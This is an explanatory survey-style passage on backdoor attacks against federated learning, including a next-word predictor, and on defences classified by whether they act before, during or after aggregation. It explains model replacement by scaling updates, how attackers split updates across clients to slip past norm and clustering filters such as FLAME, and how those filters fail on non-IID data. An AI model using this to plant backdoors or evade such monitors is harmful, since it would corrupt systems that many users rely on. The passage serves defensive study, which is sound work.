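# Defences against backdoors in federated learning, classified by when they act

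## What is a backdoor in federated learning, and what does the server see of it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server the resulting changes to the model, never the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material for a keyboard or a photo app, and much of it is private.

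The same privacy keeps the server from checking how a client trained. An attacker who controls a client, say through malware on a phone, can use it to plant a backdoor in the shared model. A backdoor is behaviour the attacker chooses that appears only on inputs with a particular feature, called the trigger, while the model works normally on everything else. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on an image classifier and a next-word predictor, and many defences have followed. Researchers usually sort them by whether they act before, during or after the server combines the clients' contributions.

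### One round of training

The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. The image classifier that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked has 2.7 million of them. Training changes these numbers over many rounds, and each round runs as follows.

1. The server draws a random sample of clients and sends each of them the current global model.
2. Each sampled client trains that model for a few passes over its own data.
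3. Each client sends back its update, the difference between the model it now has and the model it received.
4. The server combines the updates into a single change (aggregation), applies it to the global model and starts the next round.

The standard rule for the last step is FedAvg, short for federated averaging:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \sum_{i \in S_t} p_i\,\Delta_i^t, \qquad \Delta_i^t = L_i^{t+1} - G^t$$

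Here $G^t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ is the sample of clients for that round, $L_i^{t+1}$ is client $i$'s model after local training, and $\Delta_i^t$ is its update. The weights $p_i$ add up to one. McMahan and colleagues weight clients by how many training examples they hold. Much of the security literature gives every client in a round of $m$ clients the same weight, $1/m$. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, that a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence. Some versions also multiply the sum by a server learning rate, which makes the step smaller or larger than the plain average.

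The rule includes no check on the clients. McMahan and colleagues mention clients that send corrupted updates, but only in a list of practical problems they leave aside.

### A green car that becomes a bird

One of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cars and birds. The attacker wants the shared model to label green cars as birds. The malicious client trains on correctly labelled photographs mixed with photographs of green cars labelled "bird", so that its model learns the ordinary task and the backdoor together. The trigger is the car's colour, so any photograph of a green car can activate the backdoor without being altered. Other attackers use an artificial trigger, such as a small white patch that they stamp on an image when they want the wrong answer.

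Two numbers describe the result. The attack success rate (ASR) measures how well the trigger works, and clean accuracy measures how well the model does its proper job. Following the formulas in Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, with one refinement:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x \in \tilde{D} : f(x) = \tau\}}{|\tilde{D}|}, \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}}{|D|}$$

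The symbol # means "the number of", $f$ is the model, $\tau$ is the attacker's target class (here "bird"), $\tilde{D}$ is a set of test inputs with the trigger, and $D$ is a set of ordinary test inputs $x$ with their true labels $y$. $\tilde{D}$ leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, because they can count as successes even when the attack fails. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried a pixel-pattern trigger with plain data poisoning, the attack failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images really were birds.

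An attacker needs the model to have high accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor task, because a model that visibly stops working gets replaced. The obvious check, testing the new global model on ordinary images after each round, therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor. In the green-car experiment, a single malicious update raised the model's backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in one round without affecting its main-task accuracy.

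### Why honest clients look suspicious too

The server could instead inspect the updates for an unusual one, but honest updates are unusual too.

The updates would mostly agree if every client's data were a random draw from one common pool, or independent and identically distributed (IID). Client data are usually non-IID. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes differences in labels (one person photographs mostly dogs), in features (two people write the digit 7 differently) and in quantity. In McMahan and colleagues' formal version, a model's error on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to its error on everyone's.

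They tested an extreme case with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 pieces and gave two pieces to each of 100 clients, so that most clients had images of only two digits. A client with only 3s and 7s sends an update fitted to those digits alone. Averaging the updates still worked, but slowly. With one choice of training settings, the model needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 on sorted data. Later experiments tend to use a less extreme split, drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. The lower its single parameter, α, the more lopsided each client's share. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9 and Dao and colleagues 0.5, which is one reason why results from different papers are hard to compare.

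To the server, a client that labels green cars as birds resembles a client with unusual photographs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues took an image model that had already reached 91% accuracy, trained it for another 100 rounds and tested each client's submission separately. Of the 100 clients, 28 submitted a model with 10% accuracy at least once, which is no better than guessing. A server that rejected inaccurate models would therefore have rejected many honest ones. The high local learning rate contributed to this result, as did the uneven data, so gentler training might make the submissions more alike. They also found that the clients' updates were almost at right angles to each other. This may be the harder problem for a defender, because a malicious update cannot stand out by departing from a common direction if the honest updates don't share one.

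People use federated learning to learn from unusual data that no central collection contains, so a filter that removes unusual updates works against that purpose.

### Dilution, and three ways round it

Averaging itself protects the model to some extent. Suppose ten clients with equal weights take part in a round, and one parameter is currently 0.50. The attacker wants it to be 0.60, so the attacker's client sends an update with +0.10 in that position. If the other nine updates sum to roughly zero there, the average is about +0.01 and the parameter moves to about 0.51. Averaging therefore reduces the attacker's change to a tenth of its size. With a hundred clients it would be reduced to a hundredth, and honest clients' updates in later rounds may well move the parameter back.

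An attacker can respond by sending a larger update. In the example, the client sends +1.00, and the parameter is 0.60 after averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement, because applying the same multiplier to every parameter replaces the whole global model with the attacker's. If $X$ is the model the attacker wants and all ten weights are equal, the client submits $10(X - G^t)$ as its update, and the average is close to $X - G^t$. This relies on the other nine updates cancelling out, which they do better as training converges, because they then mostly reflect the quirks of each client's data. In the image experiments, the server applied only a tenth of the average of the ten updates, so the full multiplier was 100. Smaller multipliers also gave high backdoor accuracy. A client that poisoned its data but didn't scale up its update failed to plant the backdoor in a single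 round.

An attack in one round is called a single-shot attack. The backdoor it plants fades as honest clients keep training, and how fast depends on when it was planted. In the word-prediction task, backdoors from very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those from late in training tended to last a long time.

The second option is a multi-shot attack, in which the attacker sends updates of ordinary size over many rounds, so that each adds to the effect of the last before honest training erases it. This requires the server to keep choosing the attacker's clients, which the attacker cannot control. In Dao and colleagues' main test on CIFAR-10, the attack lasts 300 rounds. The attacker holds 10 of the 100 clients and the server samples 10 at random each round, so a round includes one malicious client on average, and about a third of the rounds should include none.

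Alternatively, the attacker can control more clients. If three out of ten clients submit the same change, averaging leaves three tenths of it, and none of them has to enlarge its update. More clients also help with the other two methods, since they are sampled more often and can divide a large update between them.

Each choice leaves a different trace:

- An enlarged update is long. The server can measure the length of every update (its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and one that is ten or a hundred times its natural length is conspicuous.
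- A client that returns for many rounds keeps pushing the same way. No single round need look strange, and the pattern shows only to a server that keeps a history of each client.
- Several clients that train for the same trigger tend to send similar updates, whereas honest updates point in all directions.

An attacker can avoid leaving one trace by leaving another. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided an enlarged update among 5 malicious clients out of 100, the length of each piece fell within the normal range, and the model still reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor task. Because these clients are working together, the server might look for similarity between their updates. But they can also divide the update into pieces at right angles to each other, which is how honest updates look. A defence that detects one trace should therefore work well against attackers who leave it, but may do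 nothing against others.

### The attacks that defences face

Five families of attack recur in tests of defences. They differ mainly in the choice of trigger.

- In a fixed-pattern attack, every malicious client uses the same unchanging mark, such as a white patch, in every round.
- In a distributed-pattern attack, each malicious client trains on one fragment of the mark, and the attacker puts the fragments together when using the finished model.
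- An edge-case attack, which *Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced, uses rare natural inputs that honest clients are unlikely to hold, such as aeroplanes in one airline's colours with the label "truck", so that honest training seldom corrects the mistake.
- In an optimised-trigger attack, the malicious clients compute the trigger against the current global model, looking for a pattern that already pushes it towards the target class.
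- A durability-enhanced attack shapes the update so that the backdoor outlasts the attack, for instance by confining it to parameters that honest clients rarely change.

The last family says nothing about the trigger, so an attacker can combine it with any of the others.

### What the defender has to work with

Most defences rest on assumptions like those Dao and colleagues state for their benchmark. The server is honest, receives every update in readable form, and may change the aggregation rule or the training instructions. It has no clean data to test against, because collecting such data would undo the privacy that justified using federated learning. It also does not know the trigger, so it cannot compute the ASR, which researchers can report only because they run both the attack and the defence in their experiments.

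Researchers agree less about what the attacker knows. Dao and colleagues assume the attacker does not know which aggregation rule the server uses, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker knows the server's anomaly detector and trains to evade it. Such an adaptive attacker is a harder test, and a defence that works in the first setting may fail in the second.

A server that finds nothing in the updates could still examine the finished model. *Attack of the Tails* shows theoretically that, in general, a method is unlikely to detect a backdoor in a federated model if it runs in polynomial time (roughly, a practical amount of time) or relies on the model's outputs and gradients. A particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

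The assumption that the server can read each update is the one most likely to fail in practice, because updates leak private data. In a next-word predictor, some parameters change only when a particular word occurs, so the non-zero entries of a single update reveal which words its owner has typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) proposed a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose that three clients hold the values 4, 7 and 2. The first and second agree on 5, the first and third on 1, and the second and third on 3. They send 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, 7 − 5 + 3 = 5 and 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, which add up to 13, as the true values do. The real protocol does this for every parameter, with arithmetic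 that wraps round at a fixed limit so that each masked value looks uniformly random. If up to a third of the clients drop out, the rest can help the server remove the leftover masks.

FedAvg still works under secure aggregation because it needs only the sum of the clients' updates. But as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, the server then cannot detect that the sum includes a malicious update or identify who sent it, and defences that need to inspect individual updates cannot be used.

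## How are the defences sorted, and why do surveys disagree?

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after aggregation, and many later papers do the same, sometimes with other names for the stages. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), for instance, uses "ex-ante", "ex-durante" and "ex-post". Authors still disagree about where some defences belong. One of the simplest defences shortens long updates and adds a little random noise, and different authors have placed it before, during and after aggregation.

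### The three stages

Nguyen and colleagues pair each stage with a technique, and each technique has its own assumptions.

Pre-aggregation defences look for anomalies. The server compares the round's updates and excludes those that seem malicious or gives them less weight. This approach assumes that malicious updates resemble each other. Defences that exclude clients altogether also tend to assume that the attacker behaves the same way every round, or that honest clients have similar data.

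With an in-aggregation defence, the server doesn't have to decide who is malicious. It might, for example, replace the average with a median. But malicious updates stay in the calculation and can still affect the result. Nguyen and colleagues also put in this category several defences that add noise, and one that asks clients to check the new global model.

Post-aggregation defences repair the global model. The server can prune neurons (the network's computing units) that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. The server can also make the model "unlearn" a client by subtracting that client's past updates, but it must already know which clients were malicious.

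The classes also suit different shares of malicious clients. According to Nguyen and colleagues, pre-aggregation defences can work when up to half of the clients are malicious, and some need a fairly large share because they are designed to sort malicious updates into a separate group. Nguyen and colleagues describe the other two classes as effective at smaller shares, such as below 10%.

### Defences that run on the clients

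Some defences act earlier, while the clients are training, and Dao and colleagues put these in a separate class. In FL-WBC, for example, each client looks for the parameters where an attack would have most effect and perturbs them during its own training. In FLIP, each client works backwards from the model to reconstruct likely triggers, then adds them to its own training examples so that the model learns to resist them.

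A malicious client can ignore such instructions. FL-WBC and FLIP may still help, because honest clients follow the instructions and their updates then work against the backdoor.

*Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) also has a client-side class, but its examples work differently. In one, the server sends every client a set of filters that find suspicious patches in the training images and blur them. The filters have to run on the attacker's own client to stop the attack, so they can help only if the attacker can tamper with the client's data but not with its training software. Wan and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. The filters would be useless against the attacker that Dao and colleagues assume, who controls the whole training procedure.

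A defence can need the clients' help without belonging to this class. Chen and Qu (2024), in *Overview of backdoor attacks and defense in federated learning*, compare 31 defences and keep the three stages, but record separately whether the clients have to do extra work. Ten defences, spread over all three stages, require it. One of the ten is a pruning method that repairs the global model but relies on clients to report which neurons their data activate. FL-WBC is different because it leaves the server's procedure unchanged.

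Chen and Qu also allow a defence to have two stages, as five of the 31 do. Four act before and during aggregation, and one, Lockdown, acts during and after it.

### When a defence acts and how it works

Much of the confusion comes from treating two questions as one. The stage is about when a defence acts. A separate question is how it protects the model, and there are three main answers:

- It detects malicious updates and excludes them.
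- It limits how much any update can change the model.
- It removes a backdoor that is already in the model.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates what a defence does from when it acts. It observes that detection often happens before aggregation, limiting during it, and removal after it. This is because detection is easiest while the server can still compare separate updates, and removal needs a model to repair. But a server can also limit an update before combining it, or run a detector on the finished model.

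Fenaux and colleagues put more weight on how a defence works than on when it acts. They measure an attack by its deviation, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. A malicious update that deviates a lot is easier to detect, and limiting its influence takes away most of the advantage of its size. They therefore group detection and limiting as defences against large deviations. Removal works best against small deviations, because fine-tuning can erase a weakly planted backdoor without much damage to the rest of the model. On this view, two defences from different stages may share a weakness, and Fenaux and colleagues argue for combining detection or limiting with removal.

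Other papers use labels that combine when a defence acts with how it works. *FAROS* (2026) uses "pre-aggregation detection", "robust aggregation" and "post-aggregation mitigation", which leaves no obvious place for a defence that limits updates before aggregation. *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting mainly by method, into robust aggregation and detection, and notes that detection can happen during training or after aggregation.

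### Where the classifications differ

The table compares five classifications, including the one in *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025). "Before", "during" and "after" are relative to aggregation, and a dash means there is no placement to compare.

| Defence | Nguyen and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Chen and Qu | Dao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
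|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum: keeps the update closest to its neighbours | before | – | – | during | – |
| FoolsGold: gives less weight to updates that resemble each other | before | during | during | during | during |
| Norm bounding: shortens long updates | during | before | – | during | – |
| Weak differential privacy: adds a little noise, usually together with norm bounding | during | before | during | after | – |
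| CRFL: limits the size of the global model's parameters and adds noise to them | during | – | during | after | after |
| BaFFLe: asks clients to test the new global model | during | after | during | – | after |
| FL-WBC: perturbs parameters during local training | during | – | during | on the client | – |
| FLAME: filters updates, shortens them and adds noise | before | before | before and during | before | anomaly detection |

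Two entries for Wan and colleagues involve some interpretation. They treat norm bounding and noise as one method, and the feedback-based test they place after aggregation appears to be BaFFLe.

Some authors also classify the same defence inconsistently. Nguyen and colleagues cite Krum as an in-aggregation defence in their introduction and as a pre-aggregation defence later. Wan and colleagues say that pre-aggregation defences run on the client, but they describe norm bounding as a server operation and list it under local training in their experimental settings. Dao and colleagues define Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, as in-aggregation, but test it as an anomaly detector.

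At least four things seem to be behind the differences.

**Some authors sort defences by method and others by timing.** FoolsGold looks for suspiciously similar updates, much like a detector, and detectors usually go under "before". But it produces weights for the average, which suggests "during". *Act in Collusion* (2024) puts FoolsGold before aggregation and ClippedClustering, which both clusters and shortens updates, during it. Both defences judge updates by their similarity, so the paper must separate them on some other basis.

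"Aggregation" can mean only the step that combines many updates into one. It can also mean everything the server does between receiving the updates and sending out the next model, and in that broader sense norm bounding, added noise and BaFFLe's test all happen during aggregation.

**"After" can mean after a round or after all training.** Nguyen and colleagues write in their introduction that post-aggregation defences repair the model once training is complete, although their later description doesn't require the defences to wait until then. CRFL and BaFFLe act in every round, which may be why they are in the middle class.

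**A defence may have several steps.** Classifying FLAME under a single stage requires deciding which of its steps matters most.

These differences affect which claims hold for a whole class. *Defending the Edge* (2025) states that post-aggregation defences need additional clean data. This is true of fine-tuning, but Chen and Qu record that CRFL needs no extra dataset, so the claim is false if CRFL is put in that class. The 10% figure from Nguyen and colleagues has a similar problem. Chen and Qu list BaFFLe as suitable for below 50% malicious clients, so it is an exception in either of the two later classes. FL-WBC is another exception, because Nguyen and colleagues count it as in-aggregation but list it at up to 50% in their own table.

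Classifying defences by stage can also mislead someone choosing one for a system with secure aggregation. Such a system hides the individual updates that most in-aggregation defences need. A reader who relies on the label alone might therefore rule out BaFFLe, which Nguyen and colleagues class as in-aggregation but describe as compatible with secure aggregation.

### A test by input and output

Most of these cases become easier if one ignores a defence's purpose and asks what goes into it and what comes out:

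- If updates go in and updates come out, it is a pre-aggregation defence.
- If updates go in and one vector comes out, it is an in-aggregation defence.
- If a model goes in and a model comes out, it is a post-aggregation defence.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the server receives the updates (0.3, 0.0), (0.1, 0.4) and (6.0, 8.0). A filter might reject the last update and pass on the other two. Norm bounding with a limit of 1 would pass on all three, but shorten the last from length 10 to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). Both defences act before aggregation because the server still has several updates to combine. A median taken separately for each parameter acts during aggregation because it combines the updates into a single vector, (0.3, 0.4), which no client sent.

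Under the test, norm bounding comes before aggregation. Wan and colleagues also place it there, but Nguyen and colleagues and Dao and colleagues classify it differently. The server can follow norm bounding with an average, a median or any other rule, so it makes sense to treat it as a separate, earlier step, even though it detects nothing and, like many in-aggregation defences, limits influence.

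When Krum acts depends on the version. Multi-Krum keeps several updates, which the server still has to average, so it acts before aggregation. The original Krum keeps only one update, which becomes the round's result. Although it can fairly be described as a very strict filter, it is better classed as acting during aggregation because it leaves the server nothing to combine.

The distinction also affects what a tester can measure. Dao and colleagues report Multi-Krum's precision (the share of rejected updates that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious updates that it rejected). A median doesn't accept or reject individual updates, so it has neither precision nor recall, and a tester can judge it only by its effect on the model.

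Weak differential privacy splits into two steps. The server shortens the updates before combining them and adds noise afterwards. One might ask whether the noise belongs to the combined update or to the model, but the result is the same:

$$(G^t + \bar{\Delta}^t) + \varepsilon = G^t + (\bar{\Delta}^t + \varepsilon)$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}^t$ is the combined update and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. In either case the server needs only the combined result, so it is reasonable to call this step post-aggregation. The three placements in the table are less contradictory than they look, because Wan and colleagues classify the defence by the shortening, Dao and colleagues classify it by the noise, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the whole procedure as part of aggregation.

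CRFL and BaFFLe both act after aggregation, which is where Li and colleagues place them. CRFL shrinks the global model's parameters and adds noise to them. It is easy to confuse with norm bounding, which clips each client's update instead of the global model, because authors call both "clipping". BaFFLe is a detector, but it examines the new global model instead of the updates, and either accepts that model or goes back to an earlier one. FL-WBC doesn't fit any of the three descriptions because it changes nothing on the server, which is a good reason to have a client-side class.

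### Where the test leaves a choice

FLAME combines several steps, so the test works better on each step than on the whole defence. As Fenaux and colleagues describe it, FLAME uses clustering to find and remove suspicious updates, then shortens the remaining ones to the median length and adds noise. The filtering and shortening steps take in updates and return updates, so they act before aggregation. The noise step also acts before aggregation if the server adds noise to the separate updates, as Wan and colleagues describe, but after it if the server adds noise to the combined result.

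None of these steps replaces the average, but Chen and Qu mark FLAME as acting both before and during aggregation, probably because shortening and noise limit influence, which people associate with the middle stage. If only one label is needed, "before" is better, since the filter comes first and most authors see it as the main part. Testing the steps separately can help show why FLAME stopped an attack, because shortening may have limited malicious updates that the filter missed.

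FoolsGold is harder. It calculates a weight $w_i$ for each client and then forms the sum

$$\sum_i w_i \Delta_i^t$$

One can read FoolsGold as two steps, in which the server rescales each update and then adds them up. On this reading, it acts before aggregation, like norm bounding. One can also read it as a single new rule that replaces the average. Both readings give the same output for the same inputs, so comparing inputs and outputs can't show which is right. The same is true of FLTrust, which weights each client's update by how well it agrees with an update that the server computes from its own clean data.

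A modest reason to prefer "during" is that FoolsGold's weights make sense mainly with the weighted sum they were designed for, whereas norm bounding works with almost any aggregation rule. A client with a weight of zero drops out of a weighted sum. But if the server passed the rescaled updates to a median instead, the client would still count as an update of all zeros and would pull the median towards zero. Four of the five classifications in the table put FoolsGold in the same place.

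## How does clustering find malicious updates before they are combined?

FoolsGold treats similar updates as suspect, but most clustering filters rely on honest updates being similar and a malicious one being different. These filters generally work in four steps.

1. The server describes each update by some set of features. These may be the update's own entries or something computed from them, such as the outputs of the client's model on test images.
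2. It measures how far apart each pair of updates is in those features.
3. A clustering algorithm puts updates that lie close together into the same group.
4. The server keeps the group it presumes to be honest, usually the largest, and discards the rest before averaging.

The server can cluster updates without knowing the trigger or having examples of malicious updates, but it needs a reason to trust the group it keeps. The usual reason is that most clients are honest.

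### Comparing directions

The commonest measure for the second step is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}$$

The cosine distance between two updates is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) are at distance 0 because one is twice the other, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at distance 1. An attacker who multiplies an update by ten therefore doesn't change its cosine distance to any other update.

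For the third step, an early defence called Auror used k-means, which divides the updates into a fixed number of groups. Auror forms two groups and discards the smaller. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) point out two problems with this. The server discards some honest clients' updates even in a round without an attacker. An attacker can also have a few clients send random updates as decoys, so that k-means puts the decoys in one group and all other updates, including the backdoored ones, in the larger group, which the server keeps.

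FLAME uses HDBSCAN instead. This is a density-based algorithm, which means that it looks for regions where points lie close together and treats points outside them as outliers. Nobody has to fix the number of clusters or a maximum distance in advance. With FLAME's settings it runs roughly as follows:

- It joins the two closest updates, then keeps joining updates and groups in order of the distance between their nearest members, until everything is in one group.
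- Along the way, it notes every group that contains at least n/2 + 1 of the n updates.
- It scores those groups by how evenly dense they are, keeps the best one and labels every other update an outlier.

FLAME's main addition is a minimum cluster size of just over half of the updates. Two separate clusters cannot both be that large, so only one can form. If an attacker plants several backdoors through different sets of clients, each set is too small to form its own cluster, and HDBSCAN should label them all as outliers.

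### A round that works and a round that fails

Suppose six clients send updates. A, B, C and D are honest, X and Y are malicious, and a cluster needs at least 6/2 + 1 = 4 members. The table gives invented cosine distances for two rounds.

| Pair of clients | Similar honest data | Non-IID honest data |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C and D | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A or B with C or D | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.60 |
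| X and Y | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| X or Y with A or B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| X or Y with C or D | 0.70 | 0.75 |

In the round with similar data, HDBSCAN joins X and Y at a distance of 0.05, but a pair is too small to count as a cluster. It joins A and B at 0.10, then adds C at 0.12 and D at 0.15 to form a group of four. X and Y join that group only at 0.70. The four honest clients and the full set of six are both large enough to count as clusters. The four are much closer together, so the server keeps their updates and rejects those from X and Y.

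In the other round, C and D hold different classes of image from A and B, while X and Y hold ordinary data much like A's and B's. HDBSCAN again starts with the close pairs. It joins A and B to X and Y at 0.30, and C and D join only at 0.60. The server keeps A, B, X and Y, so it accepts both malicious updates and excludes two honest ones. The malicious share of the average rises from a third to a half. Using no filter would have been better for the model, even though four of the six clients were honest.

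### The rest of FLAME

FLAME's filter is meant to remove only the malicious updates that point in an unusual direction, because they tend to have the most effect. The server then clips the remaining updates to the median length and averages them. It computes the median from all the updates it received, including rejected ones, so that the limit still reflects honest lengths if the filter has removed honest clients' updates.

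A malicious update that resembles the honest ones in both direction and length survives both steps. FLAME relies on random noise to remove its effect. The published algorithm adds it after averaging, which makes this step post-aggregation. The standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma_t = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where $S_t$ is the median length in round $t$. The noise therefore shrinks as training settles down and updates get shorter. The formula for λ comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much one data record can influence a result. Roughly, changing the record may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance δ.

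Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues use this framework to argue that enough noise makes a model free of backdoors. But they set ε to 3,705 for image classification, which gives a limit of $e^{3705}$, too loose to rule anything out in practice. Their formal argument that filtering and clipping reduce the noise needed also covers only linear models, which are far simpler than neural networks. The evidence for FLAME is therefore mostly experimental.

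FLAME's text describes distances between updates, but its algorithm computes them between complete local models, $G + \Delta_i$. This difference matters when reimplementing FLAME, because multiplying $\Delta_i$ by ten changes the direction of $G + \Delta_i$ but not that of $\Delta_i$. The filter is unaffected by scaling only if the server compares updates.

### How FLAME did in its own tests

The original tests used attacks from 2018 to 2020. One of them, constrain-and-scale, penalises the malicious model during training for deviating from what an anomaly detector would expect. On CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious clients out of 100, its ASR was 81.9% without a defence and 0% with FLAME. Clean accuracy with FLAME was 91.9%, almost the same as the 92.2% of an unattacked model. FLAME also reduced the ASR of a distributed-pattern attack from 93.8% to 3.2% and that of an edge-case attack from 42.8%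 to 4.0%, though clean accuracy in the edge-case test fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

The filter contributed less to these results than one might expect. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues report a "true positive rate" for it, but their formula divides by the number of rejected updates, so the figure is precision. It was 23.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.2% on a next-word prediction task with Reddit data, so more than three quarters of the clients the filter rejected were honest. On CIFAR-10, 13.8% of the updates it kept were malicious.

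Rejecting so many honest clients hardly affected accuracy in these tests, perhaps because the attacks began when the model was already well trained. It could matter more in a real system if the rejected clients are the ones with unusual data.

One test measured what filtering, clipping and noise each add to the defence of a model that detects malware in network traffic from household devices. The attacker wants the model to accept some malware traffic as normal. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, noise alone removed the backdoor only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which reduced clean accuracy to 54.2%. After filtering, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, but accuracy was still only 80.5%. With both filtering and clipping, the same amount of noise removed the backdoor and left accuracy at 100%.

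Combining the same kinds of steps doesn't guarantee this result. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues also tested k-means with a fixed limit on update length and a fixed amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was still 51.9% and clean accuracy was 60.2%.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter. Each of the 80 malicious clients, out of 200 in total, used a different share of poisoned data, so that their updates filled the gap between obviously malicious updates and honest ones. The filter failed as it does in the non-IID round above. It rejected only honest clients, two thirds of the updates it kept were malicious, and the ASR with filtering alone was 100%. Adding clipping and noise reduced the ASR to 0%. The researchers' explanation is that an update that stays close to the honest ones carries a weaker backdoor, which noise can then remove.

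Newer tests are less favourable to FLAME. *Defending the Edge* compares it with several other defences on CIFAR-10 with IID data. The server samples 10 of 100 clients per round, 10% of all clients are malicious, and the attack lasts 100 rounds. Across six attacks, including one with an optimised trigger, FLAME reduced the average ASR from 92.8% to 15.1%, but it didn't eliminate the backdoor as it had in its own tests. *Defending the Edge* proposes a competing defence, so the detection rates that Dao and colleagues measure independently are a better guide to how filters compare.

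Comparing every pair of updates also requires the server to read them. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues offer a private version of FLAME in which each client splits its update into two shares that look meaningless on their own and sends them to two servers. The servers run FLAME together, and neither sees an update as long as they don't collude. One round takes about six hours for the Reddit model with 100 clients.

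### Looking at something other than direction

Other defences keep the general procedure but change what the server examines.

DeepSight looks for signs of what data each client trained on. A client planting a backdoor usually trains on many examples with the attacker's target label, which affects both the last layer of its model and the model's output. The last layer has separate parameters for each class, so the server can measure how much each class's parameters changed. The server also feeds random inputs to the client's model and the global model and compares their predictions. Clients with similar training data should give similar results on both measures, so DeepSight clusters the updates by these results and rejects clusters in which too many members seem to have trained on unusually uniform data.

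DeepSight should help when honest clients fall into several groups, because the server can keep more than one cluster. But an honest client whose data are mostly of one class may leave traces similar to a malicious client's. *Defending the Edge* reports an average attack success rate of 48.6% under DeepSight, much higher than under FLAME.

FreqFed clusters updates much as FLAME does, but uses different features. It treats a model's parameters as a signal and uses a discrete cosine transform to separate slow variations (low frequencies) from fast ones (high frequencies). The server keeps only the low-frequency components, clusters them with HDBSCAN and averages the updates in the largest cluster. The hope is that a backdoor changes these components in ways the attacker can't easily control.

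FLAME treats every round separately, whereas FLDetector uses each client's history. The server predicts each client's next update from its earlier updates and the recent changes in the global model, and suspects clients whose updates keep differing from the prediction. This method is suited to detecting attacks that last many rounds, but it can do little about a client that attacks once. In a system with millions of phones, the same client may never take part often enough to build up a history.

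In BackdoorIndicator, the server trains a harmless backdoor into the global model before sending it out, using images that belong to none of the model's classes. Ordinary training tends to erase this backdoor, while training another backdoor with the same target class tends to preserve it. The server therefore rejects returned models that still perform the planted task too well. The method needs only some unrelated images, not clean data from the clients' own task, but it alters the model that every client receives.

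*CrowdGuard* (2022) has clients check each other's models. Each client runs the others' models on its own data, examines how the hidden layers respond and votes on which models look poisoned. This gives the defence access to realistic data that the server lacks. However, malicious clients can also vote, and a client's model can leak private information to whoever inspects it. CrowdGuard therefore clusters the votes to limit the influence of dishonest ones, and runs the inspection inside protected hardware so that clients never see each other's models.

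### Filters from 2025 and 2026

Recent defences mostly respond to attackers who keep their updates close to the honest ones.

AlignIns (2025) argues that earlier filters miss differences in direction, both overall and in individual parameters. The server checks how well each update agrees with the overall direction of training, then compares the signs of the update's largest entries with the majority signs among all clients. If the majority signs for four parameters are +, +, −, + and the client's are +, −, −, +, three of the four match. AlignIns rejects updates with unusually low agreement. It also rejects those with unusually high agreement, because an attacker who imitates the majority may match it too closely. In its own tests, on IID and non-IID data, it resisted backdoors better than the defences it was compared with.

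Scope (2025) tries to make a hidden backdoor more visible before clustering the updates. According to *FAROS*, the server normalises the updates, then raises each entry's absolute value to a power φ and keeps its sign. With φ = 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger goes from three times the smaller to nine times. This should make a backdoor that depends on a few large changes stand out more. The server then builds a cluster outwards from one update.

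*FAROS* (the name of both the 2026 paper and its method) identifies two weaknesses in Scope. A fixed φ suits only some attackers: if it is too low, it misses careful ones, and if it is too high, it exaggerates the quirks of honest clients with unusual data. And if the single starting update is a bad choice, the whole cluster is wrong. FAROS therefore recalculates φ in every round:

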